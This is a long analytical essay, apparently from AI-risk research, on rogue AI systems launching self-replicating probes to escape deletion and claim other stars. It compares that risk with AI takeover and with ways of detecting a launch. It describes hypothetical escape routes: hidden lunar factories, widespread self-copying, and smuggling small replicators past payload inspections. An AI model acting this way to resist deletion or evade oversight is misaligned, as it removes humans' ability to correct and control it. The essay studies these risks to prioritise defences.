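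Stone has argued that an interstellar mission launched in the next couple of decades would probably not be a point of no return. The ship would be slow, and its passengers would be in no hurry to move on to the next star, so a later mission could catch up and invite them to join a common government. This argument is reasonable for human settlers, but much less reassuring for an AI that left to escape deletion and expects to be pursued.

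Stops also cost time, however, and a single probe has to make them. Suppose the AI's probes and the human ones travel equally fast, and people launch *T* years later. If both flew directly, the AI would arrive *T* years ahead at every star. But people with the Sun's energy could send a probe directly to each target, whereas the AI's descendants would first have to stop *n* times for *τ* years each. The AI's lead is then

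*T* − *n* × *τ*

Sandberg estimates that it takes about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use. If the AI had a 50-year head start, it would then be 10 years ahead after one stop and 30 years behind after two. Advanced robots might shorten the stops to a few years or less, which would preserve most of the lead.

### Could the first arrival hold a star?

If their ships travel at the same speed, the AI may reach a star only years or decades before people do. Whether it keeps the star depends on how quickly the AI can fortify it.

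According to Stone, a newcomer has no Dyson swarm and few defences for roughly the first 20 years after arrival. Fights between spacecraft strongly favour the attacker, so the outcome would depend mostly on who had more power available. Once a basic swarm exists, Stone puts the balance at about 1:5 in favour of the defender, and possibly as high as 1:20. At 1:5, a defender could counter the entire output of an equal swarm with a fifth of its own. This second phase lasts at least a century, until the occupants can mine the star for fuel and spread their energy production over a much larger region. On these numbers, a 10-year lead would be too short to establish a strong defence, but 50 years would be enough.

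His reasons for favouring the defender mostly concern distance. A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give warning of more. The defender has a star's energy and materials close by, while the attacker has to send everything across light years. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and has to wait another century after a strike lands to find out whether it worked. The attacker would also have to occupy and hold the system, even though the defender might have hidden ships outside it, ready to return and rebuild.

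If this is right, early arrivals matter enormously. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that defence dominance, where holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it, could keep the first allocation of stars in place indefinitely. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, whoever was most powerful during the brief period of early settlement would stay powerful for good. He acknowledges that defenders have never kept such an advantage for long; castles and trenches worked until somebody invented a way past them. But he thinks invention may end once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, and then no new weapon would upset the balance.

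Stone's ratio is an informed guess, and he has changed his mind. In his earlier post, he said he was in a minority in believing that attackers would have the advantage in space. He thought then that other star systems might be easy to defend at first and would become very vulnerable once civilisations had Dyson swarms, which is the reverse of the order he gives now. In a separate online debate, one participant put the chance of defence dominance at around 80%, but noted as a serious counterargument that the most efficient megastructures may be too large and slow to dodge incoming fire. Defenders would then have to build something less productive and give up a lot of output, even if nobody attacks.

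A ratio of 1:5 also leaves a defender vulnerable, since six swarms working together could overpower one. If an AI held Alpha Centauri while people held thousands of other systems, defence dominance would increase the resources needed for conquest without making it impossible. But conquest might not be worthwhile. Sandberg points out that a defender able to convert matter into energy could burn everything it had rather than surrender it, which would leave the invader worse off. For this reason, his model treats claimed resources as safe from seizure. He makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources, however, and people who feared a hostile neighbour might fight for safety alone.

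A reader of Stone's earlier post doubted that hostile self-replicating probes were an existential danger, arguing that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be practically invulnerable unless current physics is badly wrong. Stone replied that each danger on his list could be dismissed individually, but that one or two would probably turn out to be real. If the reader is right, an AI's probes could not come back and destroy a well-defended Solar System. But the same kind of defences would protect the AI everywhere else, so humanity could still lose the rest of the universe.

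Defence dominance also helps people if they arrive first. If an AI launched slow probes and faster human craft settled the destinations before them, the AI would be at the same disadvantage as any other attacker. Strong defences therefore make a fast launch more harmful and a slow one less harmful. If defences are weak, the advantage shifts to whoever has the most resources, which in the early years would be whoever controls the Sun.

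### Could a later bargain recover anything?

Even a secure AI might give something up if it got something in return. Forethought's essay allows that star systems could be traded or given away after the first allocation. MacAskill still expects the final division to depend heavily on the first one, since those who start with nothing have little to offer.

Threatening to attack would not give people much leverage either. On Stone's ratio, people who attacked with the whole output of one swarm would force an AI with one swarm of its own to divert 20% of its output to defence, so the AI would gain from any peace that required it to give up less than that. At a ratio of 1:20, the most it would give up is 5%. And since people would have to use all their output to impose that loss, the AI might reasonably doubt that they would carry out the threat.

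Shared interests are a better basis for a deal. Sandberg notes that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the very distant future, and that using them too early can yield 10³⁰ times less. Both sides would lose almost everything if they raced or fought across the galaxies, so both have a strong reason to agree on limits. Their goals may also differ in ways that make trade easy. An AI that needed only a few stars might give up the others for little in return.

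Any such deal would have to be enforceable. MacAskill describes how two countries might bind themselves indefinitely by building AI systems that enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems and confirm what they were designed to do. Such inspection would be difficult across four light years and hopeless across a billion. Sandberg warns that coordination can't be enforced over large distances, and that bad ground rules, or none, could then lead to enormous waste. People would have to make the deal early, while the AI's probes were still few and close. After that, the AI might be unable to recall its own descendants even if it tried.

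The reader who argued with Stone had a more exotic suggestion, acausal trade, in which two parties that cannot communicate each predict what the other wants and act on that prediction, expecting the other to do the same. If it worked, distance would matter much less. Stone was not willing to rely on it for long-term safety, and could not imagine people managing it without superintelligent help. Nobody knows much about whether such trades are possible, so it would be unwise to count on recovering anything this way.

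### The decisive moment may not be the launch

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for planning is the day people concerned about AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That could be years before any AI visibly controls anything. His argument applies equally well to launches. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers are about to build their own. There is no time left to persuade them to stop, so the outcome is settled even if the conquest takes years. In another, weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In his last example, AI-driven persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously.

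Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually, and may already have begun to. One critic thought this possibility deserved more than a brief mention. If the loss is gradual, any single date for the point of no return is only an approximation, and focusing on it could distract from the influence lost before and after.

The point of no return could come well before a rogue launch. If an AI had a self-sufficient factory growing unnoticed on the far side of the Moon, it might already be too late to prevent the launch. The same would be true if an AI had copied itself so widely that nobody could find every copy, and could keep trying until one launch succeeded. People might also lose their chance through neglect, if they had made no preparations that would let them build a pursuer in time.

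But the decisive moment could equally come long after departure. A slow probe can spend decades in flight, during which people could still overtake it or prepare a larger expansion of their own. Most versions of takeover would not leave people this chance, because an AI that controls the Earth can stop them from responding.

### How much of the universe would one launch take?

The share of the reachable universe lost to the probe could be zero, if it hits a speck of dust or fails to build its first copy. It could be three stars out of more than 10²¹, if a slow probe settles at Alpha Centauri and people contain it there. The loss would be largest if fast probes work, nobody follows them and no bargain succeeds. Probes launched at 99% of light speed would then take about 97% of the reachable universe if they stopped along the way to regain speed. If they coasted, they would take about half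 of it by Ord's estimate of its radius, or about two-thirds by Sandberg's slightly smaller estimate.

A simple model shows how the outcome could fall between these extremes. Suppose an AI reaches Alpha Centauri and builds an industry that can launch near-light-speed probes at every reachable galaxy. People build the same thing around the Sun. Both sides take equally long, their probes are equally fast, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If both fleets leave at the same moment, each side gets half of the galaxies, because half of the sky is nearer to the Sun and half is nearer to Alpha Centauri. If the human fleet leaves Δ years earlier, the lost share is

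½ × (1 − Δ / 4.4)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The 4.4 is the number of years that a probe at nearly light speed takes to travel between the two stars. A human lead of 4.4 years saves everything, and a delay of 4.4 years loses everything within the probes' range.

The AI cannot start building until it arrives, so the human lead equals the AI's travel time minus the time people wait before they start building. The table shows the longest they could wait after the rogue launch. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

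| AI's speed to Alpha Centauri | Nearly nothing lost if people start within | Half lost if they start after | Nearly everything lost if they start after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 39 years | 44 years | 48 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| 99% | no delay at all | 4.4 years | 9 years |

People would have a generation to respond to a slow launch but a few years at most to respond to a fast one, and a difference of less than a decade could decide who got nearly everything. The model may be too pessimistic, since people would start with the Earth's existing industry while the AI would have only what its probe carried. People might also be able to attack the AI's half-built swarm. But the model assumes that people notice the launch, agree on what to do and are willing to settle the universe in a hurry. Many would rather take centuries to decide what to do with it.

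The assumption that the first arrival keeps each galaxy is weakest when the race is close. If both fleets left at the same time, neither side would arrive anywhere more than 4.4 years ahead of the other. Stone estimates that a new settlement remains vulnerable for about 20 years, so neither side would have time to fortify before the other arrived. The two would have to share the galaxies by agreement or fight over nearly all of them.

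## How should the lost share of the universe count in setting priorities?

Humanity might lose nothing, a few stars or nearly all of the 20 billion reachable galaxies to a rogue launch. It would lose the same galaxies in a takeover, so their number alone can't determine which danger deserves more effort. A very small chance of losing them to a launch is therefore not enough reason by itself to put launch prevention first.

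Ordinary expected-value arithmetic makes this precise. Counting only the long-term future, the expected loss from either danger is

*P* × *L* × *V* × *D*

*P* is the probability of the danger and *L* is the lost share. *V* is the value the reachable universe would have if people and their chosen successors ran it. *D* is the fraction of that value that an AI-run future would fail to realise. *D* is 1 if the AI creates nothing of value, and 0 if it does as well as people would have.

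Suppose a takeover costs humanity everything, so that its lost share is 1, and keep *L* for the share lost to a launch. As before, *T* is the probability of takeover and *R* is the probability of a rogue launch if no takeover happens. The two expected losses are then

Takeover: *T* × *V* × *D*

Rogue launch: (1 − *T*) × *R* × *L* × *V* × *D*

If *V* and *D* are the same for both dangers, they cancel out of the ratio of expected losses. A universe a million times larger would multiply both losses by a million and leave the ratio unchanged. With purely illustrative values of 10% for *T*, 1% for *R* and one half for *L*, the expected loss from launches is 4.5% of the expected loss from takeover.

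Priorities also depend on how much of each loss a unit of effort can prevent. The two losses add up to

*V* × *D* × [*T* + (1 − *T*) × *R* × *L*]

Lowering *T* by one percentage point therefore saves (1 − *R* × *L*) percent of *V* × *D*, and lowering *R* by one point saves (1 − *T*) × *L* percent. In the example, these are 0.995 and 0.45 percent, so lowering the probability of takeover by one point does about 2.2 times as much good as lowering the probability of rogue launches by one point. Eliminating rogue launches would do as much good as cutting the probability of takeover from 10% to about 9.55%.

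The value of preventing either danger depends partly on how likely the other is. Preventing launches is worth less when takeover is likely, since a takeover would make it useless, and the same is true of preventing takeover when launches are likely, because the people it saves might still lose other star systems to a rogue launch. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, an article from Forethought, argues more generally that the benefit of lowering takeover risk depends on how good the future would be if takeover were prevented. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, adds that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable. A world that only just escaped takeover might also guard its launch sites badly, which would make *R* higher than average in the cases where prevention work stopped a takeover.

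Launch prevention could still be the better use of money if it were much cheaper. In the example, it would have to reduce *R* by more than 2.2 points for the same money that reduces *T* by one point, and *R* is only one point to begin with. If *R* were higher, the case for launch prevention would depend on neglectedness, since hardly anybody works on rogue launches and the first efforts in a field often achieve the most. But takeover prevention is also still much more neglected than it should be, according to Forethought's 2025 essay on the intelligence explosion.

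### Would both AIs waste the universe equally?

The cancellation fails if the AI that takes over and the AI that leaves would use the stars differently. It also matters whether either would waste them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill points out that takeover differs from extinction because an AI that disempowered or even killed everyone would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Calling that a long-term loss requires believing that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilisation is better than none. MacAskill suspects that most readers do believe the AI's would be worse, but he sees no strong reason to think people can judge this and yet cannot judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. The same reasoning applies to a rogue launch, since the probes would also carry a civilisation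 of some kind.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the loss may be zero. If satisfying preferences is what matters morally, an AI's satisfied preferences could count as much as a person's. Technical alignment work would then be plausibly neutral for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing. The essay allows that alignment would be clearly valuable if it made future minds more likely to be conscious, but it asks for proof of this. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes the more common view that a takeover would probably lead to much worse uses of the cosmos, even if people survived it. Nobody can settle this without knowing what the AI would want. If *D* were zero, neither danger would cause a cosmic loss, and only the harm to people on Earth would remain, which comes almost entirely from takeover.

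*D* may be higher for a launch than for a takeover. An AI that conquered the Earth would control living people and all of human culture, and might preserve some of what it found, whereas a probe might carry only a simple program for making more probes. But even if the probes created nothing of value, so that *D* was 1 for the launch, a launch would be ten times as bad per galaxy as a takeover only if the conquering AI realised 90% of the value that people would have.

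This limit no longer applies if an AI fills the universe with suffering, because that would be worse than leaving it empty. MacAskill tentatively gives bads such as suffering about four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. With those weights, *D* would be between 5 and 11 if an AI created as much suffering as people would have created happiness. Evidence that fugitive AIs were especially likely to do this would be a strong reason to prioritize preventing launches. But an AI that took over Earth could do it too, and would also have people under its control.

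The possibility that another civilisation would replace ours weakens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for preventing AI takeover or a rogue launch. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. Preventing extinction might therefore be worth, for example, 75% less than it first appears. This discount doesn't apply to takeover or a successful launch, because an AI that already held the galaxies could keep such successors out.

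### How much of the future will this century settle?

On MacAskill's wider estimate, both dangers matter less than their size might suggest. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so events within a lifetime would do much to decide which kind of future arrives. He attributes most of this fall to events such as a global concentration of power, laws that AI enforces forever, and the division of the stars among human groups. Human extinction or disempowerment by AI would account for the rest, which is less than a sixth of the total variance.

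The estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and includes no separate figure for rogue launches. But a launch could be the kind of event he has in mind. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the first wave of the fastest possible self-replicating probes could permanently control almost all the resources that will ever be available. They are thinking of human settlers, but the argument applies equally to a rogue AI's probes if those arrive first.

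MacAskill also thinks that avoiding catastrophe is only part of what matters. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and permanent disempowerment this century, and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of the value of the best feasible future. These figures are close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Ensuring instead that any surviving civilisation achieved the best feasible future would gain 80% of the remaining 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

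In the expected-loss formula, *V* is the value of the future people would actually create, so a disappointing human future reduces the loss from both dangers in the same proportion. This does not change their ranking, but it strengthens the case for spending some of the money on other work, such as improving that future. MacAskill cautions that nobody knows how to improve the distant future reliably, so he puts such work in the same range of priority as preventing catastrophe, but not clearly above it.

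### Is half the universe worth half as much?

The formula also assumes that value rises in proportion to resources, so that losing half the galaxies means losing half the value. Total utilitarianism implies something close to this, because twice as many galaxies could support twice as many happy lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views linear. On a linear view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

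Many people find that hard to believe. If a flourishing civilisation in one galaxy already contains most of what matters, a launch that takes the other galaxies removes little value. The table shows how much value people would lose under three simple, illustrative rules, which assume that the AI realises nothing of value itself. Under the third rule, value has an upper limit, and a single galaxy is enough to reach half of it.

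| What people keep | Value lost, linear | Value lost, square root of resources | Value lost, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the galaxies | 50% | 29% | almost nothing |
| 1% of the galaxies | 99% | 90% | almost nothing |
| The Milky Way only | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |
| Nothing (takeover) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A rogue launch leaves people with at least the Solar System, while a takeover may leave them with nothing. If the first resources matter most, preventing takeover therefore gains priority. If value instead rises faster than resources, preventing rogue launches gains priority. Losing half the galaxies might then mean losing three-quarters of the value, though this still couldn't be worse than losing everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it very implausible that value rises faster than resources, partly because this would justify accepting a high risk of extinction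 for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that upper limits on value do much to avoid linear views. If the limit applies to the value of the entire universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny addition to the total. A curve is almost straight over so small a range, so the view is linear in practice. The limit has the effect shown in the table only if it applies to the difference humanity makes. That version has the awkward consequence that it can favour one gamble over another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall value.

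It also matters whether a view subtracts all the bads from all the goods and then applies the limit to the result, or applies a limit to the goods and bads separately. With separate limits, more happiness adds almost nothing once there is a great deal of it, while each bit of suffering still counts. On one natural version, using as little as one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends is enough to prevent a mostly great future. That is roughly the resources of one star, by Ord's count of the stars within reach. Someone with this view might therefore fear a rogue launch that created suffering at Alpha Centauri, even if people contained the AI there. But a human civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would surely misuse at least one star as well, so preventing the launch would not secure a mostly great future on this view.

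Even on a linear view, how people use the galaxies may matter more than how many they get. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than typical ones. If so, half of the galaxies used very well would be worth more than all of them used in an ordinary way. If a launch took half the universe, humanity might then lose less from the launch itself than from panicking and settling the other half badly.

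### Safety before speed

One way to guard against a rogue launch would be to settle the stars first. The best-known argument against rushing comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, which begins by estimating the enormous loss from delay. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. On these figures, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Even without simulated minds, and with only ten billion biological people around each star, the loss would exceed ten trillion potential lives a second.

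Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. Ord's cosmology also supports this conclusion. A delay of 10 million years would put only about 0.2% of the galaxies out of reach, so the same reduction in risk would justify waiting about 50 million years if losing galaxies were the only downside.

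The argument also applies to partial losses. If a rogue launch would take half the universe, cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth half as much as cutting the probability of a total catastrophe by one point. By Bostrom's estimate, that is worth more than 5 million years of delay, so on his view waiting a few decades to make launches safer is easily justified. Waiting to make takeover less likely is justified for the same reason. If rushing into space raised the risk of takeover by one point, it would have to lower the risk of such a launch by at least two points to offset that.

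Speed matters only if someone else might take the stars first. Once an AI's probe is on its way to Alpha Centauri, a few years' delay might decide who gets most of the galaxies. Bostrom's rule then favours a quick response, because delay increases the probability of a permanent loss. The lives forgone during those years are still a negligible part of the calculation.

### What if only people alive today count?

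Takeover harms people now alive, and the formula so far leaves this out. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lists the ways in which it could be a catastrophe: humanity might lose control over its future, everyone might be stripped of power and with it the capacity to live a flourishing life, or humans might go extinct. A rogue launch without takeover does none of these things, unless the AI cripples the Earth as it leaves. Writing *H* for the harm to living people gives

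Takeover: *T* × (*V* × *D* + *H*)

*H* hardly affects the comparison for someone who cares mainly about the distant future, because it is tiny compared with *V* × *D*, but it determines the result for someone who gives the far future little weight.

Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism in which only people who exist now or will come to exist matter, so the absence of possible future people is not a loss. He estimates that sudden extinction would cut an average of 40 years from each life. For the roughly eight billion people alive today, that would total 320 billion years. He compares the scale of such a disaster with that of poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction is very important but does not outweigh everything else.

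Health spending gives a rough measure of how much the deaths from an AI takeover matter. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) uses estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell to calculate that $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing the probability of a takeover that killed everyone by one percentage point would save 3.2 billion years of life in expectation, which would cost about $320 billion through health programmes at that rate. If only one takeover in ten killed everyone, reducing the probability of takeover by one percentage point would still be worth $32 billion of health spending for the deaths alone, before counting what survivors would suffer. The same calculation for a rogue launch gives a value close to zero.

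Someone who discounts future benefits reaches a similar ranking. At 2% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about one 400-millionth of the same benefit today. A probe could take decades to reach even the nearest star, and most of the galaxies it might eventually reach are millions or billions of light years away. Such a person might support launch controls if they also protected satellites or made takeover harder, but wouldn't support them just to preserve access to distant galaxies.

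People alive today might live long enough to use the stars. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give this a probability below about 1%, given how unreliable technological forecasts have been. He also argues that advanced technology might let people turn vast resources into much longer and richer lives, although wealth beyond a certain point does little for people now. If so, a rogue launch could deprive living people of resources they could use. But the Milky Way alone has about 30 stars for every person alive, so losing the other galaxies would matter to them only if they wanted a very large amount of resources.

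This possibility also changes Bostrom's advice about speed. People who hope to see the stars themselves can't wait 10 million years, so they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe. They would be less willing than a total utilitarian to slow AI down to prevent either a rogue launch or an AI takeover.

### Can anyone predict effects this far ahead?

People may be unable to predict the effects of their actions far enough ahead for those effects to matter. Tarsney's paper tests this objection to any argument that rests on the distant future. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney compares $1 million of public health spending with $1 million spent on research to prevent a catastrophic pandemic. The research does good until some event eventually wipes out its effect on civilisation's survival. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation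 that the research saved, or a new civilisation might have arisen anyway if the old one had died. Tarsney calls the annual probability of such an event *r*.

His assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the research. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours of work, about two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. He assumes that these hours raise the chance of survival by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At that rate, all the work of those thousand years would raise it by one percentage point.

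In Tarsney's first model, people settle the stars at a tenth of light speed in every direction, so the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. The research does more good than the health programme as long as *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or roughly one such event every 7,400 years. Tarsney considers this towards the higher end of the plausible range, so the research is probably the better choice. In his second model, people stay on Earth, and the research is better only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. For an Earth-bound civilisation, *r* would probably be higher than that.

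The difference between the models matters even more for rogue launches than for pandemics. If people would never have left Earth, a launch takes nothing they would have used, while a takeover still takes everything they had. *V* therefore does not cancel in a future without human settlement, and any doubt that people will settle the stars is a reason to give launches less weight relative to takeover. Such doubts are reasonable. David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the best demographic models project a shrinking human population, and that even a spacefaring people would need to be very determined to keep expanding in all directions for centuries.

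A rogue launch is also one of the events that *r* describes. If people prevented a takeover this century and an AI claimed the galaxies in the next, much of the benefit of preventing the takeover would end then. Launch prevention has the same weakness, because stopping one AI doesn't stop the next unless the controls last.

Thorstad builds his main argument on this kind of persistent risk. In his simplest model, each century has value *v*, and humanity faces the same probability *r* of extinction in every century. The expected value of all future centuries is then

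*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. Eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's value, because the danger returns in the next century. A high estimate of the risk therefore weakens the case that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

Growth in the value of each century strengthens the case for reducing risk, but only if the risk is low. Suppose value rises with the cube of time, as it might if people settled the galaxy in all directions. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 60 times *v* if the risk per century were 20%, and 75 million times *v* if it were 0.2%.

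Thorstad sees only one good way to reconcile high risk now with an enormous future, which is for the danger to pass soon. If the risk were 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160 times *v*, even without growth. If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries, it would be worth only three times *v*. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end soon unconvincing. For example, space settlement protects people from asteroids and volcanoes, but he doubts that a superintelligence in control of all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

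Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that some colonies might cut off all contact with the rest of humanity. A hostile AI can travel as a signal only if somebody receives it, and groups that left Earth to preserve humanity would have good reason not to listen. If there were enough settlements, only a few would need to survive for the future to be very large. A commenter objected that an AI could instead send automated killer probes, which need no receiver and are much easier to send than a human colony. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated colonies, but an AI that wanted raw materials might destroy them without caring that they were there. Isolated colonies are therefore a better defence against an AI that stays on Earth than against self-replicating probes.

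Rendall's broader answer, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes continuing risks from one-time risks. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. Nuclear war might be such a continuing risk. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be closer to a one-time risk, since the danger may not return if people survive it or if such AI turns out to be impossible. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other dangers. Rendall gives a subjective probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that 0.5% seemed too low but that a figure above 10% would only strengthen the argument.

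Rendall's answer takes up the possibility that AI might also end the dangerous period, an argument Thorstad explicitly sets aside. Thorstad's models cover existential risk as a whole, including the risk from misaligned AI, and treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. Whether a danger is temporary or continuing also affects how to divide effort. Takeover is plausibly a danger people face once, when AI more capable than they are arrives. Rogue launches could be a continuing danger, since any AI with access to a small replicator might try one in any year, unless people or AI systems loyal to them soon controlled enough of the Solar System to stop such launches. If the danger continued, a 20-year monitoring programme would mostly delay a launch. It would do much more if those 20 years covered the whole period in which a launch was possible.

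### Should tiny probabilities of vast losses decide?

Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common errors have inflated the value of reducing existential risks, perhaps by enough to threaten the case for reducing them. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, responds with an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² people. Even if Thorstad's corrections reduced that number a billionfold, 10⁴³ people would remain. But many philosophers worry about arguments that can survive any correction by appealing to ever larger numbers.

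Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the worry with a choice between a guaranteed utopia within the Solar System and a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the cosmos and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is worth far more, since 0.001% of 20 billion galaxies is 200,000 galaxies. Most people would think it mad to accept the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a person can hold a linear view about how good outcomes are and still follow a separate rule against taking such gambles.

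Tarsney's results have the same problem. Suppose someone gives his model of interstellar settlement a probability of one in a thousand. Within that model, they give a probability of one in a thousand to a low enough *r* and one in a million to a future in which the average star supports 10²⁵ lives at a time. The pandemic research then has over a hundred billion times the expected value of the health programme. But if the last two possibilities are independent, nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a trillion. Tarsney concludes that the case for putting the far future first may depend either on plausible but uncertain facts or on a willingness to base decisions on such small probabilities.

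The objection is strongest when someone uses the size of the universe to put launch prevention ahead of medicine or poverty relief. It is weaker against takeover prevention, which many experts would support for the sake of people already alive, based on probabilities large enough to worry about in ordinary life. When the two dangers are compared with each other, the size of the universe cancels out. If a successful rogue launch depended on six independent steps, each with an illustrative 10% chance, its probability would be one in a million. If the chance of takeover were also 10%, the expected cosmic loss from a launch would be at most about one hundred-thousandth of that from takeover, regardless of how many galaxies were at stake.

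Someone who ignores tiny probabilities still has to decide which probabilities to ignore. A single donor has almost no chance of preventing either disaster, but a government that set rules for every AI developer or every launch site might change the odds by whole percentage points. For a government, the question is whether a rogue launch is itself too unlikely to plan for, and the number of stars beyond the Solar System is no evidence of how likely a launch is.

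## Could a launch be detected and stopped?

A government that planned for a rogue launch could try to stop it before any hardware left Earth, while an AI was building industry in space, or after the probe had departed. Stopping it gets harder at each stage. Rockets leave from a few well-known places, but deep space is huge and poorly monitored, and a fast probe could pass Neptune before anyone had agreed on a response.

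### Before anything leaves Earth

Large rockets are hard to launch in secret. Roberts's *Spaceports of the World* lists only 28 ground sites that sent satellites into orbit between 1957 and 2022. About 99% of orbital launches left from ground sites, and the rest from aircraft, ships and submarines. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell lists all 7,390 orbital launch attempts in history on his website, Jonathan's Space Pages. According to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026), which uses his figures, there were 329 attempts in 2025, including 165 by SpaceX's Falcon 9 and 92 by Chinese rockets. The largest rockets fly much less often. That year, Falcon Heavy did not fly, New Glenn flew twice, and Starship made five test flights.

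Moorhouse points out in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) that launch sites are very hard to conceal and easy to sabotage. An AI that wanted to put a seed factory on the Moon would therefore need a place on somebody else's rocket, or control of a launch company. There are few such companies, and SpaceX launched 85% of all spacecraft in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. Inspectors could check most spacecraft by working with SpaceX alone, but an AI that had compromised SpaceX might get past most of the checks.

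Payloads already receive careful inspection, mostly because the owner wants the satellite to work and the launch company wants to protect its rocket. Neither is looking for weapons, and Moorhouse guesses that hiding a destructive device would currently be too easy. He suggests international inspections like those that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, carries out at nuclear sites. He is optimistic about them because the cargo he has in mind, shiploads of debris, is so bulky, but a replicator might be much smaller.

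Inspectors would probably notice Ellery's 10-tonne factory. They could compare its mass and power supply with the owner's declaration, test for nuclear material, and ask why a machine needed the tools to make its own parts. They would almost certainly miss Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, since even a small satellite of 1,200 kilograms weighs 40,000 times as much. A mining robot and a replicator may share most of their hardware and differ mainly in their programs, so inspectors would also have to understand the code and track any changes to it after launch.

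False alarms would make inspection harder. Rockets carried 4,522 payloads into orbit in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors wrongly flagged 1% of payloads and that an AI tried to smuggle something aboard once a decade. Inspectors would then investigate about 450 harmless payloads for every real smuggling attempt. The number of launches also rose by 25% in 2025, and ten more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about 3,000 a year, or eight a day.

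Spaceport inspections are still worthwhile because they would also catch ordinary weapons. But they protect against a rogue launch only until a self-sufficient industry exists beyond Earth. After that, an AI could build its probe from lunar or asteroid rock without sending it through a spaceport.

### While industry grows in space

Space surveillance today exists mainly to protect satellites. McDowell counted 32,214 catalogued objects in Earth orbit or beyond at the end of 2025, of which 14,300 were working payloads. According to Moorhouse's note, current systems cannot track anything smaller than about 5 to 10 centimetres. That is good enough to spot a factory in low orbit, but not one much further away.

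A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. The Moon is 384 times as far away as a satellite 1,000 kilometres overhead, so the same object there returns an echo about 20 billion times weaker. Telescopes do better because they use sunlight, but they can study only part of the sky at a time, and small dark objects reflect very little. Stone notes that astronomers struggle to find asteroids hundreds of metres across. Those searches can take many years because asteroids, unlike self-replicating machines, don't multiply in the meantime.

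The Hoover Institution recommends combining ground and space sensors to monitor satellites and debris continuously. Watching for a rogue launch would require a similar network around the Moon and among the asteroids. Moorhouse suggests that anyone with a lunar base might agree to let others monitor its launches, and perhaps override them. An AI in hiding would not sign such an agreement, but if every legitimate operator had declared its sites, any undeclared site would be suspicious once detected.

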